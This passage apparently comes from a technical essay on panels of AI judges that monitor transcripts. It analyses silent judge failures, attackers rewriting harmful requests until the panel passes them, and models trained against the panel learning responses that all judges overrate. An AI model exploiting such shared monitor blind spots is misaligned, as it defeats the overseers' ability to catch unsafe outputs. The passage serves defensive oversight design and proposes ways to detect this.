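Milzman assumes that a failed source sends a blank signal, so the user knows it has failed. Evaluators can also fail without the user knowing. Suppose a software update makes judge B pass every transcript. In the example with 100 unsafe transcripts, a system that raises an alarm only when both judges flag used to catch 81 of them and now catches none. A system that raises an alarm when either judge flags used to catch 99 and still catches 90. A's verdicts carry the same information in both systems, but that information protects the developer only if the combining rule can use it without B. A sudden change in how often the two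 judges disagree would be a warning sign that is easy to compute.

### When something searches for the panel's errors

Unlike the effect of an outage, the effect of optimising against a panel of judges depends on which errors the judges share. If a developer trains a model against the panel, or an attacker keeps rewriting a harmful request until it passes, the process selects for whatever the panel gets wrong.

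Suppose judges A and B each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests, and the system blocks a request if either judge flags it. An attacker tries 32 rewrites, and each has the same independent chance of getting through. If the judges' misses are independent, each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance, and the attacker succeeds 28 per cent of the time. If the judges always miss the same requests, each rewrite has a 10 per cent chance, and the attacker succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the same as with only one judge.

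Yet the second pair has more redundancy than the first under Hi-Fi, and the same amount under BROJA. A developer who chose judges with high redundancy for resilience could end up with the pair that gives no extra protection against search. Redundancy means that two judges carry the same information. In a shared blind spot, neither judge has any information, so having both is no better than having one.

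In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab analyse this problem for judges that give numerical scores. They write judge $j$'s score for a response as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that is the same for every response to a given prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies with the response. Offsets can't change which response wins, so only the errors are open to exploitation. If the judges' errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of their average score has variance $v = \sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of effective votes from Kohli's formula. As the panel grows, $v$ approaches $\sigma^2\rho$. That remainder is the shared error, and averaging can't remove it.

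Now let a generator produce $K$ responses and keep the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from the offsets, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, provided that large errors are no more common than in a Gaussian distribution with variance $v$. The bound looks like this when each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1:

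| Panel | 32 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Four judges, error correlation 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.94 |
| Unlimited judges, error correlation 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.63 |
| Four judges, independent errors | 1.32 | 1.86 |

Four judges with independent errors have a lower bound than any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The bound keeps growing slowly as the search covers more responses. With 1,000 responses, an unlimited number of judges with this correlation has about the same bound as one judge with 32 responses.

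These are upper limits, and some are loose. Afrin and Shihab also show that the quality lost by not picking the best response is at most twice the corresponding value in the table. In their simulations with Gaussian errors, the loss never exceeded 12 per cent of that limit.

Disagreement between judges reflects only the part of their errors that they don't share. Averaging reduces that part, so the danger is the shared error, which disagreement doesn't measure. A panel can agree closely because its members are right or because they share an error, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish the two. If the true quality were a little higher on some responses and every judge's error correspondingly lower, all the scores would be the same. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs some outside measure of quality.

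If an outside measure is imperfect, its errors look like errors that all the judges share. Two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. An automatic check of the answer and a human label might meet this condition, but two related language models probably wouldn't.

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to five real judges on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the panel picked one by its average score. The five-judge panel picked a correct answer for 10 per cent of the 120 test problems, although about 37 per cent had at least one correct answer among the 32. On average, single judges did about 3 percentage points worse, and their scores overstated quality more. None of the more sophisticated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. Only 3 per cent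 of the small model's answers were correct, so these results are weak evidence about panels that supervise capable models.

They also derived a guarantee that doesn't assume Gaussian-like errors, only that scores stay within a known range. With the 80 pairs of answers available to estimate the errors, the guarantee was too loose to rule anything out. It would have needed about 100,000 pairs to be useful.

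The most important assumption for safety is that the judges' errors keep the same statistical properties while the search goes on. The bounds still hold when each new response depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors average zero and have no fatter tails, given everything the search has already found. Training a model against a panel can easily violate this, because the model may learn to produce the kind of response that all the judges overrate. Estimates of redundancy, conditional mutual information and detection rates made before training would then describe transcripts that the model no longer produces. After each round of training, the developer can check for this by having people label a fresh random sample of the transcripts that the whole panel passes.
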